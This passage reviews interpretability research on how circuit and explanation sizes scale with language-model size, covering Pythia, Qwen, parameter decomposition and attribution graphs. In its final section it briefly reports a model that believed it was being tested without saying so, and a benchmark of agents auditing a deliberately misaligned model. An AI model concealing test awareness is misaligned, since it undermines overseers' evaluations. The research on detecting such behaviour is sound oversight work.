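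Part of that growth may come from how the model is divided into components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the share of all edges that belong to a circuit, averaged over 15 circuits for each Pythia model. The share generally falls as models get larger, except in the 1-billion-parameter model. The number of layers and heads in each model explains this pattern. The last column below estimates the number of edges in each circuit relative to Pythia-70m, assuming every component can connect to every component in later layers.

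| Model | Layers and heads per layer | Share of edges in the circuit | Estimated edges, relative to Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 and 8 | 30.9% | 1 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 and 16 | 4.4% | about 9 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 and 8 | 9.1% | about 2 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 and 16 | 2.8% | about 6 |

Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only a third as many heads, and its circuits have about a quarter as many edges. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of layers and heads, but Pythia-1.4b's circuits are more than a third smaller. Four models are too few to be sure, but circuit size here seems to follow the number of components more closely than the number of parameters. If so, the correlations that Tigges and colleagues found may partly arise because larger models usually have more heads.

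### Attention design and concentrated circuits

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention heads matters more than a model's size. Each head in Pythia has its own weights, while in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, several heads share the weights that determine what information they copy, a design called grouped query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to eliminate 80% of the model's performance.

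| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model can't continue repeated sequences. The facts are ones that every model in the family knows.)

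Neither family shows a steady increase with scale on all three tasks, and the gap between the families is large. This is fair evidence against the idea that circuits must spread out as models grow, but weaker evidence about attention design, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges this and suggests training matched models with and without shared heads. In the results for facts, the paper's text gives eight removals for the smallest Qwen model, but the table gives one.

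The counts don't measure the size of an explanation either. Removing one shared component in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads, so a single removal does more damage there than in Pythia. More importantly, the number of heads whose removal makes the model fail a task can be far smaller than the number needed to perform it, and knowing that a task depends on a head doesn't explain how the model performs the task.

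In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer, which suggests that it may do general processing that almost any task needs. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm. Removing the critical head and testing the model on unrelated text would better test whether that head is specific to these tasks.

### Are circuits for algorithmic tasks smaller?

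Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, appear to have the comparison that the other studies lack. They report circuits for an algorithmic task and for language tasks in the same models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method trains sparse features for each layer, groups related features into clusters, and searches the clusters for a circuit. These are their figures for Llama-7B, a language model from Meta:

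| Task | Nodes | Edges | Share of the model's accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 198 | 3,412 | 87% |
| Recalling facts | 312 | 4,891 | 85% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 487 | 9,123 | 81% |
| Choosing a sensible ending for a passage | 734 | 18,456 | 74% |

On modular addition, the circuits grow from 49 nodes in the smallest GPT-2 to 347 in Llama-70B, a sevenfold increase, while the model becomes about 600 times larger. But the circuits don't meet the same standard, since the smallest model's circuit preserves 97% of the model's accuracy and the largest model's only 82%. This weakens the evidence that algorithmic tasks have compact circuits and that circuits grow slowly with scale.

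Uddin and colleagues' paper has more serious problems. They say the modular-addition circuits use frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, and the networks in section 4 use frequencies such as 14 and 35. They report that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small found a 47-node circuit in four hours. The search can't have been exhaustive, because a single layer has 6,144 features in their setup, which gives about 10¹¹⁸ possible sets of 47. They say clustering makes the method efficient, but in their own test it ran in less than a third of the time without clustering. They also credit a well-known paper on circuit pruning to the wrong authors.

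The circuits also leave out attention, which is the only part of a transformer that can bring together information from the two numbers in a sum. Uddin and colleagues report the share of the model's accuracy that a circuit preserves, but not the accuracy itself. If the model was guessing almost at random, a circuit that preserved 97% of its accuracy would explain nothing. These figures are too unreliable to support the claim that algorithmic tasks need smaller circuits, though it may well be true.

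Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, use a sounder design. They study ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and in one setting they take the smallest set of edges that reaches a faithfulness of 0.85 on each task. This standard suits size comparisons, although their question is how much the circuits overlap.

The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but they differed from the circuits used when the model had to spell out the same sum instead of solving it. The circuits depended mostly on the ability a task required and much less on its wording. A new way of writing a problem may therefore not need a new circuit, which is mildly encouraging for keeping explanations short. All the sums have three terms, so the experiment doesn't show how circuit size changes with longer sums.

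This work largely omits tasks with many steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers models of up to 4 billion parameters, leaves them out and warns that more complex tasks may show different trends. Tigges and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because they chose tasks simple enough for small models to learn. Tasks that only large models can do may allow a wider range of algorithms, and the steps that stayed the same in the Mary and John task might vary in those tasks.

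## How the standard of completeness changes the size

Researchers tested most of the circuits in the previous section only by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking that the model could still do the task. Stricter tests give larger circuits, in some cases more than ten times larger. The 2022 study of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small gave an early sign of this.

### Thirteen heads or twenty-six

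Wang and colleagues sorted their circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes. Three of the classes work together to detect the repeated name.

| What the heads do | Classes | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a name occurs twice | duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | 4 |
| Copy the remaining name to the output | name movers | 3 |
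| Push against the name they attend to | negative name movers | 2 |
| Copy the remaining name if the name movers fail | backup name movers | 8 |

The eight backup heads don't normally supply the answer, so they are in the circuit only for completeness. Wang and colleagues suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

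Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole network's, while the 26-head circuit's score differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit is the better explanation on faithfulness alone, but it does worse on completeness. When the researchers removed random groups of heads, or a whole class of heads, from both the 13-head circuit and the network, the network often kept much more of its score. The 26-head circuit's score stayed close to the network's in these tests.

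The 26-head circuit isn't complete either. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to choose heads to remove from both the circuit and the network, at each step adding the head that most widened the gap between their scores. The gap reached 3.09, compared with the full network's score of 3.56, and the 13-head circuit did about as badly. The groups of heads the search found usually mixed several classes and had no obvious meaning. So nobody knows how many heads a complete circuit would need.

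The count and the explanation also leave out whatever the neurons contribute, as they kept running normally in all these tests. Removing any one layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### Small circuits that cover few inputs

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, in which one name always appears twice and the other once. They used their understanding of the circuit to write passages that should make it fail, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. With both names repeated, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original templates. The heads that steer attention away from "John" also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the templates. The explanation was enough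 to suggest where the model would fail, but it would have to be longer to cover what the model does there.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested how well a circuit found on one version of a task works on other versions. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each version in up to three models. They counted a circuit as transferring to another version if it was about as faithful there as the circuit found on that version, allowing for noise.

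| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The difficulty of the box task can be varied by changing the position in the list of the object the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (On this scale, 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a model with everything ablated.) Circuits also overlapped less when their positions were further apart. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of the edges that appear in either circuit, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. If those two circuits are the same size, their union has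 about 42% more edges than either one alone.

Circuits most often transfer in only one direction, sometimes from harder examples to easier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found mainly from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. A circuit found on easy examples may therefore be too small for hard ones, and one found on hard examples may include parts that aren't needed for easy ones.

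Rai, Geva and Yao kept every circuit in these comparisons at 5% of the model's edges, so they didn't measure how much larger a circuit has to be to cover more versions. Another of their tests suggests that 5% is more than one task needs. They searched for a single circuit on a dataset that mixed addition and box questions. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone, although only 43% of its edges were also in that circuit. On the box questions it scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a circuit found on those questions alone. The circuits found on one task alone were nearly useless on the other.

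Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from the two separate circuits, so it looks more like two mechanisms side by side than one that does both tasks. Its high score could easily hide this. A circuit for a single task could also contain separate mechanisms without anyone noticing. Rai, Geva and Yao suggest grouping examples by which edges matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the versions well in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

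### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. They drew three datasets from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four, then found a circuit for every dataset in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

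The circuits for different frequency bands had different edges, and those for rarer words were consistently larger. But the edges found for one band also helped on the others, which suggests that the models don't handle rare words by a separate, more complicated mechanism. In the four larger models, the edges common to most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even circuits from the same band differed between datasets. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the pruning method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that its choice depends on small differences in the data.

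A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. One check for this used small transformers trained on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablations in six of these networks confirmed that the rules used different components, and the method detected the difference. It could still have missed differences inside a component or very small differences in accuracy.

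The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that a difference in edges doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had already made this point and recommended comparing circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap. The studies also get the same result on the kind of task they share, continuing a sequence, where all nine pairs transferred both ways. Replacing a common word with a rare one probably doesn't change the steps of copying, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first might. A failed transfer is better evidence of a different mechanism than a difference in edges is, though it could also mean that the search missed edges that the first version uses only weakly.

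In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for several circuits at once, with a penalty for overlap. They found structurally different circuits for one task that were all faithful, sparse and complete by the paper's criteria. If a task has many equally good circuits, the size of any one of them depends partly on which one the search finds.

The size also depends on settings that researchers rarely vary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved their pruning threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of about two or three, while the measure of transfer changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. They also compared two ways of testing a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. The more common method, which they call source-level evaluation, keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected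 edge. Testing at source level raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a paper counts only the selected edges but tests at source level, the circuit it tests for faithfulness is much larger than the one whose size it reports.

### What recurs across prompts and across tasks

An explanation of many tasks could still be fairly short if the tasks share parts, because those parts would need explaining only once. Li and Subramani measured this sharing in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components that mattered most. A task's circuit consists of the components that are in that 10% for at least half the prompts. They found circuits once with attention heads and whole layers of neurons as the components, and once with individual neurons. They scored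 importance with two methods, and the table separates the two results with a slash.

| | Heads and whole neuron layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for addition does about as much damage to an unrelated task as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons.

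With the first scoring method, circuits of heads and layers for two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appear in either. If the circuits are the same size, adding a second task to an explanation lengthens the list of components by only 28%. The work of explaining those components may grow by more. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole layers of neurons. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, which may do different things for different tasks, so a researcher may have to explain the same layer more than once. At the level of neurons, most pairs of tasks shared almost nothing, so adding a second task would roughly double the list.

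Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap may reflect general-purpose parts that help models generalise. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task. These parts might be worth explaining, but they reveal little about how the model adds numbers. Addition was the only task whose circuit had clearly task-specific parts. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

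The scoring method affects which components a circuit contains at least as much as the task does. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their heads and layers, less than half the overlap between circuits that one method found for different tasks.

### Brackets and the limits of inspecting one component

Looking at single components can mislead researchers even when they know exactly what a task requires. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in strings of two kinds of brackets nested at most four deep. A conventional program would keep a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and check the last one. Earlier researchers had reported attention heads that do something similar by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

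Wen and colleagues prove that a network doesn't need a stack-like attention pattern. Under an assumption about what the first layer computes, a network can be right at every length only if the effects of each matched pair of brackets cancel out. If they didn't quite cancel, the small leftover effects of thousands of copies of the same matched pair would add up until they hid which bracket was still open. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight and so contains no trace of a stack.

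The trained networks were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns varied almost as much as random ones. The average squared difference between the attention patterns of two networks trained from different seeds was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy. A researcher who inspected one head at a time might describe a different mechanism in every network, or resort to listing the attention weights.

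One weight matrix may not be enough to distinguish two networks. A large enough random transformer can provably be pruned in two ways to get networks that do different things but are identical in any one chosen matrix. The proof constructs these networks by pruning, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

These results rule out less than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict attempts to explain a particular network at the level of circuits, and that readable attention patterns can still arise. The variation between seeds also dropped to 0.24 in one set of networks with a simplified first layer. The balance condition is a very short explanation, since one equation describes what otherwise different networks have in common. Networks that came closer to satisfying it did better on strings about 16 times longer than those in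 training. For these networks, the short explanation seems to exist only for the network as a whole. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for nested brackets, which works by averaging over the whole string, is consistent with this.

### Splitting up the weights

If a mechanism can be spread over many heads and layers, counting heads or neurons may be the wrong way to measure it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into pieces that needn't line up with its architecture. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called components. The aim is a short description of the mechanisms used on each input, which they turn into three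 requirements:

- *Faithfulness*: the components must add up to the original weights. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' use of the word, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component should be simple, which they measure by how many independent directions its matrices use.

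During training, APD estimates how much each component contributed to an output, keeps only the top few, and adjusts them to reproduce that output. It recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions across layers.

APD would need a lot of compute and memory for a language model because every component is as large as the network. A follow-up, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each lies in one weight matrix and is the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD also trains a second network to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each token, and checks the predictions by reducing the others by random amounts.

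In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. the change in the model's output when a search procedure, the adversary, chooses the most harmful way to switch off the supposedly unneeded pieces
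2. the change in output when the amounts switched off are random
3. the number of pieces needed for each token
4. how often each piece is needed, which discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs
5. the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights

The adversary and the penalty on frequent use are the main additions to SPD.

The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average token needs 205, or 2.1%. Describing all 10,000 pieces takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the matrices themselves contain about 28 million weights. The decomposition therefore shortens the description of each token but does not compress the whole model much.

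The 205 pieces also fall well short of reproducing the model. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. A stricter limit on the loss would presumably require more pieces per token.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the pieces further, keeping only those needed to predict one word in one sentence. They did this once with the adversary and once without it.

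| Prediction | Model's probability | Pieces without the adversary | Pieces with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" → "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" → "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "< u , v" → ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

Six pieces give a simple explanation of "her". Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, the six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895, much higher than the whole model does, so the circuit looks excellent by the usual test of faithfulness.

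The adversary can switch the pieces missing from the six-piece explanation partly back on, in any combination, but can't change the six. This reduces the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that promote other outputs. With the 150-piece explanation, the probability under the same attack is 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which seldom tested for it. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* similarly warns that, in sparse models, optimizing only for small size and good task performance can produce misleading circuits.

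Some of the gap between six and 150 comes from the settings. For "her", Bushnaq and colleagues gave the penalty on the number of pieces a weight of 1.0 without the adversary and 0.09 with it, so the smaller circuit was also penalized much more heavily for its size. The bracket example is a fairer comparison because the two weights were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05. The adversary still made that circuit about 11 times larger.

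The standard also changes how the tasks compare. Without the adversary, closing the bracket takes more than twice as many pieces as choosing a pronoun, but all three predictions take about the same number when the adversary is included. Three examples with different settings can't establish a trend, but they show how growth measured under one standard might not appear under another.

### From one input to all of them

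A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers everything the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build global explanations by combining local ones, and they use the adversary partly to make this possible.

A fake decomposition illustrates the problem. It has a separate component for every input in the training data. Each component gives the right output for its own input, and every other component counts as unneeded there. One more component makes the sum equal the original weights. Each local explanation is then perfect and consists of a single component, but together they form a lookup table that someone could write without looking inside the network. The table grows with every new input and can't be used to predict anything about inputs that aren't in it.

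The fake explanation passes because the test switches off all the unneeded components at once. It fails when they can be switched off in any combination, because the component invented for one sentence will usually spoil the output if it stays on while the network processes another. Suppose one set of components explains input A, another explains input B, and both explanations survive every such combination. Then the two sets together must give the right output on both inputs, so the local explanations can be merged without contradicting each other.

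Merging also saves space when the explanations overlap. The explanations for "her" and "his" have 150 and 160 pieces and share 95 at the same positions in the sentence. Merged, they have 215 pieces, so the second sentence adds 65 instead of 160. The whole model uses only about 10,000 pieces, so the list of pieces can't grow beyond that, however many sentences it covers. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet combined local explanations on a larger scale, and each pair of interacting pieces may need an explanation of its own.

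It is also unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, to track how far the model's predictions move under attack. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. The explanations in the table had to withstand only four steps, so a stronger adversary would probably make them larger still.

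Demanding complete robustness would cause a different problem, because the only complete explanation would then include nearly everything. An adversary with enough freedom can add up tiny, meaningless effects from thousands of unused pieces until they change the answer, much as worst-case errors loosened the proofs in section 3. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher might want to perform, and on which inputs, and requiring the explanation to hold under those. The size of the explanation would then depend on its intended use.

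### Short lists of weights and short explanations

A list of pieces can be complete and robust without explaining the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show how strongly each piece influences the next, but you can't calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. They admit that their method, too, shortens only a proxy for the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

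In modular addition, a description of the weights can be much shorter than an explanation of what the neurons compute. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, all the neurons with the same frequency read different mixtures of one cosine and one sine, so about two of the pieces that VPD uses would cover the input weights of roughly 128 neurons. Those pieces leave out what the neurons do with the two waves. To explain that, Yip and colleagues needed an integral and measurements of how evenly the neurons' offsets are spaced.

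## Whether explanations of frontier models would be too large

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, can have terabytes of weights. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody is likely to turn those weights into an account short enough for a person to grasp. Their argument rests on three premises:

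1. A large model's behaviour depends on a vast number of facts, exceptions and weak influences, many of which follow no simple rule.
2. A useful explanation has to cover the exceptions, because that is often where the risks arise.
3. No short explanation can cover them. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.

They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules.

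### From terabytes to a paragraph

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes. A paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about two billion times smaller than the model. But the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the size of an explanation, and the explanation of the modular-addition network in section 4 was far smaller than its weights.

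Large models almost certainly contain too much information to explain in a paragraph, though. By the counting argument in section 2, a million unrelated facts, each with a thousand equally likely answers, take about ten million bits. That would fill more than a thousand paragraphs, but it is less than a millionth of the size of the weights.

The claim that a short explanation would make a much smaller model possible is weaker, because a short description can be very slow to use. If a network learned a board game entirely by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, and they can take up far less space. But using this description means repeating the training, which produces the same network and not a smaller one, and the description explains hardly anything. For a language model, it would also have to include the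 training text. So the claim is wrong about descriptions in general, but it is probably right about any description that would let a person predict what a language model will do.

An explanation has to cover the exceptions if it is meant to rule out a rare catastrophe, but it may not have to if it is meant to show why a model failed one test. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. That drop is good evidence that the explanation was incomplete, while the months of work show only that it took a lot of effort to find.

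### Millions of readable parts

The essay also cites a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. His remark is evidence against simple rules for this task, but a network could still consist of a very large number of parts that are each easy to understand.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neural networks are already interpretable. Cammarata retrained an old image classifier called InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, where earlier researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron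 for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If this holds generally, larger networks need more labels, but each label is no harder to write.

Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

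By these figures, a parts list for Qwen3-32B would be roughly 66 million words long, or about 660 books. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles per neuron, which makes about 3.3 million poles to label at 20 words each. That is far too much for a person to remember, but it would take up less than a hundredth of the space of the weights, and its length would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

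Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single idea with offshoots, but a stricter rater might count separate jobs. The rating tool can also count too many jobs. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool had used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

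Even if every label is right, a parts list, like the lists of weights in section 8, leaves out how the parts work together to produce an answer.

An explanation can also be shorter if its parts recur across tasks or models. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, thinks rigorous work on small models may reveal recurring motifs that would make larger models easier to explain (*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Gao also thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to create an interpretable GPT-2.

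*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) goes further, saying that efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed if similar networks didn't form similar circuits. That seems too strong, because researchers could still explain the few most important models one at a time. The evidence for similarity is mixed. Pythia models of different sizes use much the same steps on the Mary-and-John task, but networks trained on modular addition from different random seeds use different frequencies. Researchers can probably reuse the outline of an explanation more often than its details.

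### Many rules and many exceptions

If every verb in an artificial language forms its past tense by adding "-ed", the explanation of the past tense is one line long, however many verbs the language has. English has the same rule but also a couple of hundred irregular verbs. Some of these follow small patterns, such as "sing" and "sang", and others, such as "go" and "went", need separate entries.

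Researchers choose synthetic tasks partly because one known rule covers every case. Their experiments show how the explanation of that rule changes as the input gets longer or the number of symbols rises. A frontier model also has to apply long rules to long inputs, but the larger problem may be how many rules and exceptions it has learned. Slow growth on synthetic tasks gives some reason to hope that the explanation of each rule would stay manageable. It provides almost no evidence about the number of rules and exceptions, because a task family with a single rule can't show how fast that number grows.

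The quantization model, which Michaud (later the first author of the MIPS study) and other colleagues proposed in 2023, offers a way to think about that number. It treats a language model's abilities as a long list of separate skills that the model either has or lacks. Some skills are useful all the time and others hardly ever. If skill number k is the kth most useful, the model assumes that

how often skill k is needed ∝ k^−(α+1),

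where α is a positive constant. Training teaches the most useful skills first. Once a network has learned the first n, the loss that remains comes from all the skills it lacks, and adding those up gives

remaining loss ∝ n^−α.

If each skill takes up a similar amount of room in the network, n is proportional to the number of parameters, and loss falls as a power of network size. Researchers observe roughly this pattern in real language models.

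An explanation with one entry per skill would then grow in proportion to the network, which is graceful by the definition in section 1. This growth looks much worse when plotted against performance. If α were 0.1, halving the remaining loss would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many skills, and so 1,024 times as many entries.

The required completeness matters just as much. For a network that has learned a million skills, with α again at 0.1, the formula gives these figures:

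| Share of the occasions when the network uses a skill | Skills to explain |
|---|---|
| 69% | 1,000 |
| 90% | about 62,000 |
| 99% | about 730,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 |

An explanation of the thousand most common skills would look accurate on ordinary text, but it would leave out 999,000 others, including nearly all the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has counted the skills in a frontier model. Real skills probably share parts and differ in size. Michaud and colleagues found plausible candidates for skills, such as continuing a numbered list, by grouping a small Pythia model's predictions by which weights they depended on. But a few clean groups don't show that the rest of the model's behavior divides up the same way.

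### Explaining one prediction at a time

Nobody has to read a whole encyclopedia to look up one fact, and perhaps nobody needs the whole explanation of a model to answer one question about it. Anthropic tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it had released to the public, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers built attribution graphs, which trace how the model arrives at a single output token:

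1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to interpret.
2. They run it on one prompt. Each active feature becomes a node, and each edge measures how much one feature directly contributes to another.
3. They remove the nodes that matter little for the chosen token, then group similar features by hand.

For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one path in the graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin".

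The researchers got a satisfying account from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The method handled prompts of up to roughly 100 tokens. Longer chains of reasoning produced larger graphs. They also accumulated more error, because the substitute features lose some information at every step.

This is a serious limit for current models, which may write many thousands of tokens while working on a task. In the four-layer model in section 8, an average token needed 205 pieces. At that rate, a local explanation of every token in a 100,000-token transcript would have 20.5 million entries. Many would repeat, and the total would grow only in proportion to the transcript's length, but a reader would still have to work out which entries mattered.

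Some behaviors of production models do have short explanations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm interact with a refusal feature, which makes the relevant attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

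One feature therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. The explanation is short because the question is narrow. The question doesn't cover how the model knows the answers or how it recognises harmful intent, and either of those could need a much longer explanation.

One commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering questions one at a time doesn't avoid the problem of size, because being certain of an answer requires knowing enough about the rest of the model to rule out hidden structure that would change it. The commenter also doubts that approximate arguments will do much better in practice, because models contain backup parts and parts that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found both in GPT-2 small. The argument does show that short answers come without a guarantee, but not that they are useless, since people act on uncertain explanations in most other fields.

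### Explanations for AI systems to read

A paragraph is a sensible limit for human short-term memory, but an AI system can read millions of words. If AI systems read the explanation, it could be long, provided it was organised well enough to search.

The most relevant evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

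Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed the findings by other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing that model's training data.

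The descriptions are short partly because a language model as large as the original processes them, so a few sentences can stand for thousands of numbers. They may be very useful, but they aren't a compact description of the model. They also describe what the model represents at one point without tracing how it got there, and training doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret.

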